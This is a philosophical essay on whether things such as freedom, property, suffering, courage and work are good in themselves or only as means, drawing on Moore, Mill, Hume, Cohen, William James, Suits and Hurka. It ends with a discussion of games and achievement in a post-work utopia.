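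The ice-cream experiment doesn't show that anyone valued points for their own sake, because the students who chose the longer task then exchanged their points for pistachio ice cream instead of keeping them. They may have been drawn to the bigger number, or have assumed that pistachio was better because it required more points. To find out whether people can come to want the points themselves, an experimenter would have to see whether anyone kept working for points that could no longer be exchanged. Even that wouldn't show that the points were good in themselves, since people can want worthless things.

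The experiment shows that a means can lead people, within minutes, to choose differently than they otherwise would have. Mill's miser presumably became a miser over years, so the two cases may have different causes.

### Is freedom only a means?

Moore's claim about freedom has many opponents, including the political philosopher Ian Carter. In *The independent value of freedom* (1995), Carter distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion, from the value of freedom "as such", which depends on how much freedom a person has overall.

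In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, Carter (2021) notes that liberals argue about whether to increase freedom and how equally to share it, so they seem to think that the *amount* of freedom matters. If freedom were valuable only because of the particular things it lets us do, we could talk about those things and stop using the word "freedom". He concludes that freedom is valuable as such, and that we should measure it without asking how good anyone's options are.

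This contradicts Moore only if "valuable as such" means "good in itself", and it may not. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, says the phrase could mean either that freedom has final value or that it is useful for many possible ends without being tied to any one of them. Pellegrino finds Carter defending the second view at length. Savings are useful in this way. You can value them without planning to buy anything, because you don't know what you will need, but they are still a means. If freedom is like savings, Carter has given a good reason to protect freedom in general, and Moore could agree with him.

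Pellegrino also describes a case that seems to support the stronger view. In the 1970s, Vasilij lives in Moscow and Rose in New York. Both are happy, committed Communists, and neither feels coerced. Rose could have lived in many other ways, but Vasilij could not. Many people think Rose has the better life. The only relevant difference seems to be her freedom, so freedom must be worth something apart from what she does with it.

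It is hard to judge Vasilij's life without remembering what could happen in Moscow to people who changed their minds. If that is why we prefer Rose's life, we value her freedom as protection in case she changes her mind, which makes it a means. We can add to the case that neither of them would ever have changed their mind. Some people will still prefer Rose's life, but probably fewer, and with less confidence.

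Pellegrino thinks that freedom has no value of its own, and argues for this with three examples. Ludwig has played the piano since he was five and never had the chance to consider another life. Franz, the son of poor peasants, came to the violin late, by his own choice, and became an acclaimed performer, though he is less gifted than Ludwig. Wolfgang has freely drifted from one failed scheme to another and achieved nothing. According to Pellegrino, anyone who gives freedom independent value has to say that Wolfgang's life is as good as Franz's and better than Ludwig's, which he considers absurd.

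But that follows only if nothing except freedom counts, and Carter thinks the value of particular options also counts. Suppose Ludwig's music is worth 10, Franz's is worth 9, and the freedom that Franz and Wolfgang had is worth 3. Then Franz's life scores 12, Ludwig's 10 and Wolfgang's 3, which is the order Pellegrino thinks is right.

Another of his objections is more serious. If every extra option adds some value, however trivial the option, then enough trivial options will outweigh any valuable one. Say each option adds 0.1 just by being there, and a life of music is worth another 10. Someone whose only option is music has a total of 10.1. Someone who can choose between 102 brands of toothpaste, and nothing else, has 10.2. Carter could avoid this by saying that extra options add less and less, so that they never add more than 3 in total. But the obvious reason they would add less is that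 they become less useful, which makes freedom sound like a means again.

Autonomy, understood as choosing for oneself from a wide range of options, is slightly different, and Thomas Hurka defends its intrinsic value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, many people believe that developing autonomy is an important or even indispensable part of a good life, though it isn't obvious why autonomy matters. Hurka answers, roughly, that a person who chooses one career out of ten has also turned down nine, so more of how her life goes is her own doing. Ludwig's career, by contrast, was mostly someone else's doing.

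This is a better answer to Moore, because it identifies something that could be good about choosing apart from its results. It won't convince someone who doubts that making more things happen is good in itself. A person who turns down nine dull jobs doesn't seem to have achieved much more than a person who turns down one. And if Hurka is right, the good lies in the choosing, so options that one never considers might still be worth nothing.

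Pellegrino himself proposes that freedom makes other things more valuable, or allows them to have value at all. He compares freedom to the silly jokes friends make at each other's expense. Such jokes might be nasty between strangers, but they are part of what makes a friendship good. In the same way, a life of music is better if the musician chose it. A wasted life may even be worse if the person freely chose to waste it, which would explain why Wolfgang's freedom doesn't seem to redeem his life.

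If this is right, Moore was only partly right about freedom. Freedom could be worth nothing by itself and still be more than a means, because it could be part of a valuable whole, a freely chosen life. A designer might give everyone a splendid career and loyal friends without letting anyone choose them. Moore's view implies that nothing would be missing from that world, while Pellegrino's implies that something would be. Pellegrino's view seems more plausible, even to people who see no point in having many nearly identical products to choose from.

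The argument doesn't apply equally to every freedom in the sample future. Choosing whom to marry may well be part of what makes a marriage good. The freedom to publish a newspaper seems to matter more for its results, such as the exposure of corrupt officials. A utopian who lists "freedom" as one item may therefore be grouping part of a good life with several means to it.

### Taking an end for a means

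People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real good as a mere means. Moore's opponents can say he has done this with freedom. Moore would say that hedonists, who believe pleasure or happiness is the only thing good in itself, have done it with almost everything. Hedonists can reply with Moore's own charge, that he has mistaken mere means for goods in themselves, since they think his list of goods is full of things valuable only because they make people happy.

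Most people think it is worthwhile to write a great novel or cure a disease, even apart from any enjoyment. Roger Crisp suggests that we might well think so even if it were false, because accomplishments usually bring satisfaction and useful results, and our ancestors had good reason to honour people who achieved things. Matthew Silverstein makes a similar argument about contact with reality. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant illusions. His explanation is that people who stay in touch with the facts generally end up happier, so we come to want contact with reality and keep wanting it even in an imaginary case where it would make us less happy.

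The argument has these steps:

1. Accomplishment and contact with reality usually bring happiness.
2. People tend to end up wanting, for its own sake, whatever usually brings happiness.
3. So we would want accomplishment and contact with reality for their own sake even if they were mere means.
4. So the fact that we want them this way is little or no evidence that they are good in themselves.

This is a serious challenge to anyone whose only reason for calling accomplishment good is that people want it. But it doesn't show that accomplishment is a mere means, because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. A child might believe that seven eights are fifty-six only because her teacher gives out sweets for that answer, but her belief is still true.

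A similar explanation fits pleasure. Animals that enjoyed eating probably ate more and left more offspring, so we would be drawn to pleasure whether or not it was good in itself. Hedonists' best reply is probably that pleasure is a special case, because we know directly what it feels like and its goodness is part of the feeling. But a mathematician who has just understood a beautiful proof may find its worth just as obvious, and hedonists then have to explain why she should trust her impression of pleasure but not her impression of the proof.

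Many people would still value accomplishment if they knew that it wouldn't make anyone happier. This doesn't settle whether accomplishment is good in itself, because both sides expect it. People would go on wanting a real end, but they would also go on wanting a means they had long been used to wanting, as a miser goes on loving money after he has stopped wanting anything it could buy.

Another argument for hedonism is that every accomplishment we admire seems bleak if we imagine it without any pleasure, so the pleasure must have been what made it valuable. Moore thought this was a subtler error, caused by forgetting about organic unities. Suppose that pleasure alone is worth 2, an accomplishment that nobody enjoys is worth 0, and an enjoyed accomplishment is worth 10. Then the pleasure is the only part with any value of its own, but it accounts for only 2 of the 10. A hedonist will reject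 these numbers, but the example shows that an accomplishment could be worthless without pleasure and yet contribute most of the value when the pleasure is there.

Some people make the stronger claim that nobody ever wants anything except her own happiness. They say that a mother who helps her son does it because believing that he is well makes her happy. Yudkowsky replies with the case of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She can't have been aiming at her own future happiness, since she wasn't going to have any. She had to think of her son being alive in order to try to save him, and the thought may have been pleasant, but her goal was his survival, and the thought only let her aim at it. This is a good reply to a claim about what people want, but a hedonist can accept it and still say that happiness is the only thing *worth* wanting.

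### When a means becomes part of the end

Mill was a hedonist who agreed that people want virtue, and even money, for themselves. He also held that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. It seemed to follow that happiness is not the only desirable end. Mill answered that a former means can become part of happiness, which he saw as a whole made up of things like music, health and, for some people, virtue. A person who has come to love honesty gets pleasure from being honest and pain from failing to be. Mill thought this was fortunate, because life would contain very few sources of happiness if we could never acquire new ones.

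In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his book, Moore was scathing about Mill's claim that money can be part of happiness. He asked how actual coins, which aren't in the miser's mind, can be part of happiness if happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore argued that Mill needed a strict distinction between means and ends, but then abandoned it by treating a means to happiness as part of happiness.

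Moore is obviously right about the coins, but Mill can be read in a better way. Mill explains the love of virtue by the pleasure of being *conscious* of having it, so perhaps he should have said that the miser's enjoyment of his wealth is part of his happiness. Moore thought that the enjoyment of a sunset is a whole that includes awareness of the colours. He could likewise say that the miser's enjoyment includes awareness of being rich, although he might not have thought that enjoyment worth much.

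Moore's other criticism was that Mill had confused what people desire with what is desirable. Mill was more careful in one place, where he noticed that a person of settled character goes on doing the right thing out of habit, without any thought of pleasure. He wrote that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good", and he valued such a habit as a means, because other people can rely on it. But if habit proves nothing about intrinsic value, it is hard to see why a desire acquired by association should prove any more. Mill could answer that the acquired desire brings real pleasure, which is enough for a hedonist. This answer also implies that loving money is as good as loving virtue if they bring equal pleasure. Mill seems to accept this, since he distinguishes the two loves by how they affect other people.

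Someone designing an ideal future can accept Mill's psychology and still ask for whom these things are ends. Letters began as a way to reach people far away, and some people now love writing and receiving them even when a phone call would be easier. If letters disappeared, those people would lose a real pleasure, but their grandchildren might never miss it. Whether the grandchildren would be worse off depends on whether letters allow a kind of closeness they couldn't get any other way.

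## How can natural necessity be told apart from value?

Two sisters on different continents have stayed close by writing letters. If they valued the letters only as a way to keep in touch, a telephone would have served them just as well. But perhaps each also values reading sentences that the other spent an hour getting right, which a telephone couldn't give her.

The sisters' need for letters is a natural necessity if the letters are only a means to their closeness, since different laws of nature could remove that need. If the letters are part of the closeness itself, the need is a constitutive necessity, and no change in the laws could remove it. Moore makes this distinction in section 19 of *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*.

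The same thing can be necessary both as a means to something and as part of it. Conversation keeps a friendship going, as watering keeps a plant going, but it is also much of what the friendship consists of. So showing that conversation is useful to friends doesn't show that it is only a means.

### Changing the laws of nature

We can turn Moore's distinction into a question to ask about any item in a proposed future:

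> If the laws of nature changed so that everything else in this future could exist without this item, would we lose anything of value by removing it?

"Laws" here must include facts about human nature and what resources are available, since many means are necessary only because of those facts. If the answer is no, the item is at most a means. If the answer is yes, the item is either good in itself or part of something that is, but we can't tell which from this question.

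Medicine is fairly easy to classify as necessary rather than good in itself. If bodies repaired themselves overnight, people would still have the long lives and relief from pain that medicine gives them now, so we could close the hospitals without losing much. We might lose the kindness of a nurse who sits up all night with a frightened patient, but it is harder to say whether that would be a loss, because her kindness requires someone to be frightened.

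People would be safe without the police if no knife could cut skin, or if nobody wanted to cut anyone, so the police are a means to safety. But people with knife-proof skin might still hate each other, and that world would be worse than one where everybody gets on. So when we ask what we would lose if there were no police, we have to hold everything else fixed, including how people feel about their neighbours.

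Suppose every child woke up on her tenth birthday knowing everything school would have taught her. She would know why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but she would have missed the moment of first understanding it. If that is a loss, the sample future should mention discovery instead of school, because many schools offer very little discovery.

Friends cheer us up, drive us to the airport and tell us when we are being unfair. If we could get good cheer, lifts and honest advice without having any friends, most people would feel they had lost one of the best things in their lives. A hedonist would disagree, provided everyone was just as happy. This thought experiment can't settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether friendship is good in itself.

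A friendship can have parts that no law of nature could provide. Under different laws, two people might come into existence one morning with affection for each other and matching memories of twenty years as friends, but those laws could not make the twenty years have happened. If a shared past is part of an old friendship, these two people don't have an old friendship.

We may be bad at answering this question. Before anyone could record sound, a listener might have thought that being near a singer was part of what it is to hear a song, because he had never had one without the other. We could make the same mistake about other things that we have never seen apart. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that two things can be separated when they can't. Someone can write "friendship, but without the time it takes" and not notice that no such friendship is possible.

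There is no mechanical check for either mistake, but it helps to describe an ordinary day in the changed world and see what is missing.

### Justice in a world of plenty

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), asked much the same question about justice, by which he meant mainly respect for property and promises. He imagines that nature gives everyone whatever they could want. The weather is always mild, so nobody needs clothes, and wild plants make delicious meals. People spend their days on music, poetry, contemplation and conversation with friends. Hume thinks every other social virtue would flourish in this world, but justice "would never once have been dreamed of", because anyone whose apple was taken could easily pick another.

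We already treat air like this. Nobody owns it, and nobody wrongs others by breathing a lot of it. Hume adds that where land is plentiful and water is scarce, people have sometimes owned the water and left the land to everyone.

Hume then puts the scarcity back but imagines that everyone cares about everyone else as much as about themselves. Nobody needs a promise from a neighbour who already wants to help, or a boundary between their fields. Families come fairly close to this. He also mentions religious enthusiasts who tried to hold all their goods in common and went back to private property once selfishness returned. Even if property is only a means, they had given it up before the facts that made it necessary had changed.

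Extreme want makes justice useless, just as plenty does. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it. Hume thinks justice is useful only because our situation lies between these extremes, and he concludes that its usefulness is the only source of its merit.

This seems roughly right about property. It is less convincing about fairness in general, because an endless supply of apples doesn't make everything plentiful. A father of six has only so much attention, and a child he always ignores has a complaint even if she has all the food she wants.

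In another, more troubling case, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are too weak to resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. He says we should treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't restrain us, because it would be useless. But it would be very useful to the creatures. Hume remarks that Europeans were tempted to see American Indians this way, and so threw off all restraints of justice in dealing with them. The law-change question avoids this mistake if we ask what *anyone* would lose, not just what the people strong enough to make the rules would lose.

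Hume's imagined world of plenty has no work or property, but it still has friendship and the arts. These are very nearly the goods that Moore ranked highest among things good in themselves, although Hume wasn't trying to list such goods.

### Principles that survive a change of facts

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a general argument of this kind in *Facts and principles* (2003). His opening example, which Rossi (2015) reproduces in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, is about promises. Someone says that we should keep our promises because people can't carry out their projects if others break promises to them. This principle rests on a fact, and the fact presumably matters because we should help people to carry out their projects. That deeper principle doesn't depend on the fact. If it turned out that broken promises never hindered anyone's projects, we would lose this reason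 for keeping promises, but we could still believe that we should help people with their projects.

Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out the three premises of the general argument. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which we would still accept if we stopped believing the fact.
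3. If the more basic principle rests on a fact too, we can ask the same question again, but we will soon reach a principle that doesn't rest on any fact.

So anyone who holds a principle because of a fact must also hold one that doesn't depend on the facts. Cohen was describing how a person's principles support one another, and he agreed that people need experience to arrive at them. According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, he thought he was contradicting most political philosophers, who hold that certain facts, such as those about human psychology, justify even our most basic principles.

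Cohen's argument applies to a utopian who says we should protect freedom because, here and now, nothing good can exist without it. She relies on a further view about which things are good, and that view can't rest on the same fact. If she has never worked out that view, she doesn't yet know which good things freedom is needed for.

The argument doesn't show that anything is good in itself, since the last principle in the chain might be about duties or rights. The last principle also isn't always the one we are surest of. A reader of Bertram's post pointed out that our most secure commitments need not be the most abstract ones. For example, most of us are more confident that we should keep our promises than we are in any theory about why.

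David Miller objects that even the most basic principle depends on facts, because it presupposes that people can do what it requires. For example, the principle that we should respect people's will makes no sense unless people can will things, so it seems to rest on the fact that they can.

Cohen replied that this fact gives us no reason to accept the principle, because people must also be able to will things for anyone to *frustrate* their will. A fact that fits a principle and its opposite equally well can't be a reason for either. Rossi compares this to Elizabeth Anscombe's example that an order to clench your teeth presupposes that you have teeth, but having teeth gives you no reason to clench them.

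Rossi isn't satisfied with Cohen's reply. He argues that a principle, like a fact, doesn't support any particular action on its own. If each needs the other, it seems arbitrary to say that only the principle provides support. He also suggests that the reply may preserve Cohen's view as stated but make it uninteresting, because few people would care to affirm a principle that can't apply to anyone.

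Rossi is right that we can't get from a principle to a decision without facts. But someone describing an ideal can accept this and keep the part of Cohen's argument that she needs. Facts about what is possible determine which futures she can choose from, but not which one is worth choosing. It also helps to distinguish, as Thomas Pogge does, between principles that mention facts in their content and principles that apply only if certain facts hold. "In a famine, share your food" mentions a famine, but a well-fed person can accept it even when there is no famine.

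### A week at Chautauqua

It is fairly easy to see that an ideal future doesn't need hospitals for their own sake. Many people find it much harder to believe that such a future could do without suffering, danger and struggle altogether. They suspect that a life without these would lack something, whatever the laws of nature were.

The philosopher and psychologist William James had this suspicion after visiting Chautauqua, a lakeside resort in New York State devoted to education and culture. He describes the visit in "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture printed in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (1899). The resort had model schools, popular lectures, sports of every kind and a choir of seven hundred. It had no poverty, crime, drunkenness or police. It closely resembled the sample future. James went for a day out of curiosity and was so charmed that he stayed for a week.

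He was astonished to feel relieved when he left. He complained of the "atrocious harmlessness of all things" there and longed for something savage, even something as bad as a massacre, to restore the balance. He decided that Chautauqua lacked any sign of people straining against danger and death, because good had won so completely that no trace of the struggle remained.

This reports one man's mood at the end of a holiday, and James himself soon distrusted it. On the train to Buffalo he saw a workman high on an iron building frame, and realised that he had been looking for heroism in books while people risked their lives all around him. He had complained as a spectator who wanted to see struggle, and that is a poor reason for wanting other people to go through it.

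The example of the workman doesn't support the complaint either. Suppose someone invents a safety harness that makes his job perfectly safe. Nobody thinks we would have any reason to keep it from him, as we would if the danger were part of something valuable. We admire his courage because the building has to go up and somebody has to do the dangerous work, but it would be better if it could go up without the danger.

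James quotes Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer and found the life hard, barren and hopeless, and he agrees that nobody should have to stay in such a life. He concludes that a significant life combines an ideal, meaning some goal that is new to the person who has it, with courage and endurance in pursuing it. Neither is enough by itself, so a dreamer who never acts on his ideal falls short, as does a labourer with no ideal who endures a long day just to earn his supper.

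On this view, Chautauqua might have been all right. James admits that some of the visitors must have had inner struggles he couldn't see, and he thinks people will always have the chance to combine effort with an ideal. His view still seems to require some difficulty, since nobody can endure what is easy, but difficulty need not be an evil. A woman who spends a year learning a piece of music that is slightly too hard for her has to persevere, but nobody has to suffer much for it.

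### Pity for real and imagined pain

Courage and compassion are harder to keep in an ideal future than perseverance is, because they seem to be *about* bad things. Without pain there would be nothing to pity, and this looks like constitutive necessity, since no change in the laws of nature could produce compassion without suffering as its object.

In sections 129 to 133 of *The Ideal*, Moore argues that compassion needs only the *thought* of suffering. He calls compassion a mixed good, a whole that is good although it includes, as an essential part, something evil or ugly, or the thought of it. Compassion combines an awareness of pain with a hatred of it. The object matters as well as the feeling, because pity for someone's well-deserved happiness would not be admirable. So compassion would lose its value without the thought of pain.

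But the pain doesn't have to be real. When we watch *King Lear*, we pity a man who never existed. Moore thought that appreciating tragedy was a great good, and that it would be no better on the whole if Lear had really suffered.

He did allow that compassion for real suffering is better in one way. Considered as a whole, in the sense that leaves out the value of its parts, it is worth more than compassion for a character in a play. But the real suffering comes with it. Some invented numbers make this clearer:

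| | Pain | Compassion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pain that nobody pities | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Real pain with compassion | −10 | 4 | −6 |
| Imagined pain with compassion | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If someone is already in pain, compassion raises the value of the situation from −10 to −6, even if it doesn't help the person. This is a reason to value compassion for itself in the world as it is, but not to cause pain so that people can pity it, because a sad play has a value of 3 and hurts no one.

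Moore concluded that we have no reason to think an ideal world would contain any real evil. He applied this to theodicies, which are attempts to explain why a good God allows evil. Their defenders may argue that evil is a necessary part of some greater good. Moore agreed that this is possible in principle, but he saw no reason to believe it in any actual case.

The numbers in this argument are only illustrative, and different ones could reverse its conclusion. Suppose a paper cut is worth −0.5. If sympathy for a real paper cut were still worth 4, the total would be 3.5, and having the cut would be better than seeing the play. Moore can reply that sympathy for a paper cut is worth much less than 4. As long as the value of pity shrinks along with the pain, small pains are no more worth having than large ones.

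Large audiences are more of a problem. Suppose a thousand people feel compassion for one man's real pain. If each person's compassion is worth 4 and his pain is worth −10, the total is 4,000 − 10 = 3,990. If the same people watched a play instead, and each person's response was worth 3, the total would be 3,000. On these numbers, real pain gives a higher total than the play whenever more than ten people feel compassion for it, which would give us a reason to injure someone in front of a large audience.

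Hardly anyone will accept that. Moore could avoid it and keep his conclusion by refusing to add up the thousand responses, as his principle of organic unities allows, or by withdrawing the claim that compassion is better when its object is real. But he simply asserted that the real evil is always enough to make the total negative, and this example suggests that he needed to explain why.

He also believed that the ideal would contain the thought of evil, because tragedy and compassion are great goods and nobody has shown that leaving them out would improve the whole. A planner who abolished suffering would be doing well, but if she also abolished sad plays so that nobody had to think about suffering, she would be making the same mistake as the philosophers who left matter out of the ideal.

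James quotes the English writer Fitzjames Stephen, who worried about future people crossing the ocean in a ship so steady that they never feel they have left land. They would have a pleasant trip, but they wouldn't know the sea the way people who had fought it in small boats did. Similarly, people who had never suffered might be able to follow *King Lear* without knowing what the suffering in it feels like.

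People in an ideal future might need some suffering to understand what pain is like. This would be a natural necessity, because it depends on how people happen to learn. Under other laws of nature, they could be born understanding pain. Even in this world, an ideal future would come after thousands of years of real suffering, some of it recorded in diaries, so it is hard to believe that its people would need more.

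### Can you be brave about an imaginary danger?

Moore treats courage in the same way as compassion, but the two differ when the suffering or danger is imaginary. Someone who weeps for Lear feels something like compassion, but imagining that you face a lion isn't brave, however well you imagine it. You know that you can stop at any time and that nothing will hurt you.

Courage requires a belief that one is in danger, but the danger doesn't have to be real. A soldier who crosses a field to rescue a friend, wrongly believing that it is full of mines, is as brave as if the mines were there. An ideal future could therefore have brave acts without danger if people were kept deceived. But Moore thought that falsely believing that an evil is real makes a mixed good worse than ordinary fiction does, and he seems right. A world in which people kept throwing themselves in front of bullets they didn't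 know were harmless would be ridiculous and rather cruel.

So brave acts seem to need either a real danger or a mistake. Moore's argument works for tragedy and fairly well for compassion, but it doesn't show that an ideal future could still include brave acts.

One reply is that being brave is what is valuable, and a person can be brave without doing anything brave, just as a good swimmer is still a good swimmer on dry land. She could be ready to risk her life for a friend and live to ninety without ever having to. People may become brave only by facing danger, but this is another natural necessity, and under different laws of nature they might simply grow up brave. The reply leaves something out if the value lies in brave acts. That may be so, since we honour people who ran into burning houses but seldom those who were only willing to.

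Another reply is that danger is only a chance of harm. If a climber gets safely down from a dangerous mountain, she has been brave and nothing terrible has happened, apart from her fear. We can conceive of a world where all the climbers are lucky, so the Absolute Good could include real danger without disasters. The Human Good can't depend on that much luck. If a thousand people each take a 1% risk of dying, we should expect about ten to die, so a utopia that includes the climbing has to include the deaths.

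Courage is also possible without serious danger. It takes courage to admit a mistake in public, or to tell someone you love them without knowing what they will say. These acts risk embarrassment or disappointment, which are real but small evils. Perhaps an ideal future would keep these risks, and perhaps Moore was slightly wrong to think it need contain no real evil. Even so, those evils would be far smaller than James's massacre. We can ask anyone who insists that only mortal danger produces the best kind of courage whether she would take away the workman's harness.

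### When necessity is a good reason

A description of the best achievable future can still include things that are not good in themselves. Moore objected only to indifferent things whose necessity nobody had shown.

To show that something is a natural necessity, a writer has to say which good it serves and why people can't get that good without it. Vaccination, for example, protects children from measles, and under the laws of biology there is no equally safe way to protect them without a vaccine. So a description of the Human Good can include vaccination, along with the child's sore arm, which is a real but minor evil. In the Absolute Good, children would be healthy without needing vaccination.

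Jobs for everyone would be harder to justify. The writer might say that people need jobs in order to have bread. But a society could bake enough bread for everybody while employing only some of them, so the need for bread only explains why some people have to work. She might then say that people without jobs become lonely and lose their self-respect. That is true of many people now, but she would have to show that the cause is lacking a job, rather than lacking money or living among people who look down on the unemployed. If the cause is either of those, her future could fix the problem without giving everyone a job.

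A claim of necessity also has to fit the rest of the description. In the sample future, nobody falls ill, so its author can't defend hospitals by saying that sick people need them. She can defend them if they are the reason nobody stays ill for long, but then she should correct the claim that nobody falls ill.

Compassion has a place in the Human Good for a different reason. As long as people die, others will grieve for them, and Moore thought that when an evil can't be avoided, it is better in itself that someone pities it. A utopian who expects people to die should therefore want others to feel compassion for the mourners, even if it doesn't help them.

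## What would be worth doing if nothing needed to be done?

A world without hospitals or police would still leave people plenty of other work. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue, Bernard Suits imagines a society where machines controlled by thought do everything that needs doing. *Yorke on Games #6*, by the philosopher Christopher Yorke, quotes Suits's description of this society, where yachts and diamonds are as easy to pick up as breadfruit in Tahiti. Suits thought people there would spend their days playing games.

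His title comes from Aesop's fable about the grasshopper who plays all summer while the ant stores food, then has nothing to eat in winter. The usual moral is that we should be like the ant. But the ant works only to have food for the winter. In a world without winter, the work would be pointless, and the grasshopper would be the one who knew how to live.

To defend this, Suits had to say what a game is, although Ludwig Wittgenstein had made games his main example of a concept that nobody can define. Suits's short definition is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The longer version has three parts:

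1. The player has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
2. The rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching the goal, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand.
3. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

Suits remarks, in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reproduces, that outside games people think it irrational to put needless obstacles in their own way. The third part of the definition matters because people often use slow methods without wanting to. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a harvester isn't playing a game, but he would be if he owned one and used a scythe because he enjoyed it.

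Nearly any job could survive in Suits's utopia as a game. One of his characters could order a house by telepathy but builds it himself, because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka (2019) describes the utopians as turning activities that are means for us into games they choose for their own sake.

Suits concluded that playing games is the best thing there is, since everyone would mainly play games once they had everything else. But the activity people spend the most time on need not be the best one. Someone on holiday may spend more hours in a deckchair than talking to her friends and still think the talking was the best part.

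Erspamer and Ridge find a contradiction in the book. Suits held that games need inefficiency, which he defined as using more of a scarce resource than necessary. Nothing is scarce in utopia, so nobody there could be inefficient and there could be no games. One solution is to define games by difficulty instead, since walking on your hands is harder than walking on your feet however much time and energy you have.

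### Is difficulty good in itself?

Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good* (2006), give rival accounts of what is good about playing games. Hurka argues that doing difficult things is good in itself. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement, unless you have a disability that makes it hard, and building up a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. In both cases the difference seems to be mainly difficulty. He adds that achievement is part of what is missing from life in the machine of pleasant illusions, where someone might believe she had climbed Everest without having climbed anything.

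He offers a simple model of how much an achievement is worth. Each goal a person reaches, other than by luck, is worth 1, plus 1 for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are therefore worth 7. Now suppose the seven form a plan, in which four small steps serve two larger ones, two steps each, and those two serve a final goal. The small steps are worth 1 each, the larger ones 3 each and the final goal 7:

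**4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17**

If bad luck ruins the last step, the 7 disappears and the total falls to 10, even though the person did everything just as well. But the model gives the same totals whatever the final goal is, whether curing a disease or getting a ball into a hole.

Hurka thinks that people who play for love of the game get a further good, because loving something good for the feature that makes it good is also good. So a golfer who enjoys golf because it is hard has this further good, which a professional who plays only for the money lacks.

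Hurka argues that a process can have value of its own, even when its goal is trivial. A natural objection is that if it doesn't matter whether the ball goes into the hole, it is unclear why it should matter that someone got it there by a difficult route. Aristotle's view supports this objection, since he thought that when an activity aims at some further product, the product is better than the activity. In reply, Hurka cites Marx, who expected people to go on producing things for the sake of producing them once scarcity was over.

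A man who spent forty years sorting the sand on a beach by size, following a plan with thousands of stages, would get an enormous score on Hurka's model, but most of us would say that he had wasted his life. Hurka can answer that sorting is repetitive, since he suggests that a string of similar steps may be worth very little. If the man also had to grind his own lenses, invent new sieves and learn to predict the tides, he would seem mad but rather impressive, which gives Hurka some support. Yet the same ingenuity would surely have been better spent on something that mattered.

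Hurka agrees. He compares winning a chess tournament with freeing a nation from oppression, supposing both are equally difficult. Freeing the nation has better results, but he thinks it is also a better thing to have done in itself. He cites Derek Parfit's example of a person who works all his life to save Venice. If Venice survives after his death because of his efforts, his life was better than it would have been had the city been destroyed.

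On Hurka's view, an activity has more intrinsic value when it produces something good, and the activities of Suits's utopians can't have this extra value. They can take every step that farmers and doctors take now, but the food and the cures are available anyway. Hurka still thinks a utopia could be better on balance than any world where people's work is useful, just as a world without real pain could be better than one with real pain and compassion for it.

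Tasioulas thinks the main good in games is play rather than achievement. This fits a father who is bad at table tennis but enjoys an afternoon of losing to his daughter. It explains less well why players practise. In *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, Hurka makes a similar point against C. Thi Nguyen, who finds much of the value of games in the aesthetic experience of one's own actions, including the harmony between one's abilities and the challenge. Hurka observes that a novice struggling up an easy rock face has as much of that harmony as an expert struggling up a hard one, so the harmony gives the novice no reason to get better.

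Hurka raises a problem for games in utopia in the same essay. Serious games are hard partly because players have to perform well under pressure, and he thinks most people feel real pressure only when money or a career depends on the result. He quotes the golfer Lee Trevino, who said that pressure is playing for five dollars with two in your pocket. Nobody could be in that position in a utopia where even diamonds are free. People could still fear looking foolish in front of their friends, so some pressure would remain, but championship golf might be easier there than it is in our world.

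### Could games fill a life?

John Danaher takes up Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), which considers two responses to machines that do our work better than we can. In the "Cyborg Utopia", people upgrade their bodies and minds to keep up with the machines. In the "Virtual Utopia", they stop competing and spend their time on games and other pursuits with little at stake. Danaher prefers the second. He and Sven Nyholm later argued, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), that automation already threatens achievement at work. A doctor who only passes on a machine's diagnosis, for example, can hardly claim it as her own achievement. If they are right, seeking achievement in games looks more attractive, but by Hurka's argument, a person who used to diagnose patients and now wins at chess has probably traded a greater achievement for a lesser one.

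On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher examines Yorke's objection that Suits's utopia is unintelligible because we have no clear idea of the games people would play there. Yorke thinks we need one, particularly since Suits wants us to start designing those games now. Danaher notes that "utopian game" is ambiguous. In one sense, everything people do in utopia is a game, because no obstacle there is necessary. (This stretches the word, since someone listening to a record isn't overcoming anything.) Games in this sense would include carpentry, which we understand perfectly well, so Yorke's objection has to be about games that people design specially for utopia.

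"Unintelligible" still seems too strong. Somebody in 1400 could not have described baseball, but could sensibly have believed that people would invent good new games. We can't judge, though, *how good* a life spent on games not yet invented would be. That matters if people in utopia live for thousands of years, because chess and carpentry may not keep them interested that long.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

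In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) calls a world like Suits's "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, supposes here that all goes well, and that machines have become far more intelligent than people and can do almost anything better.

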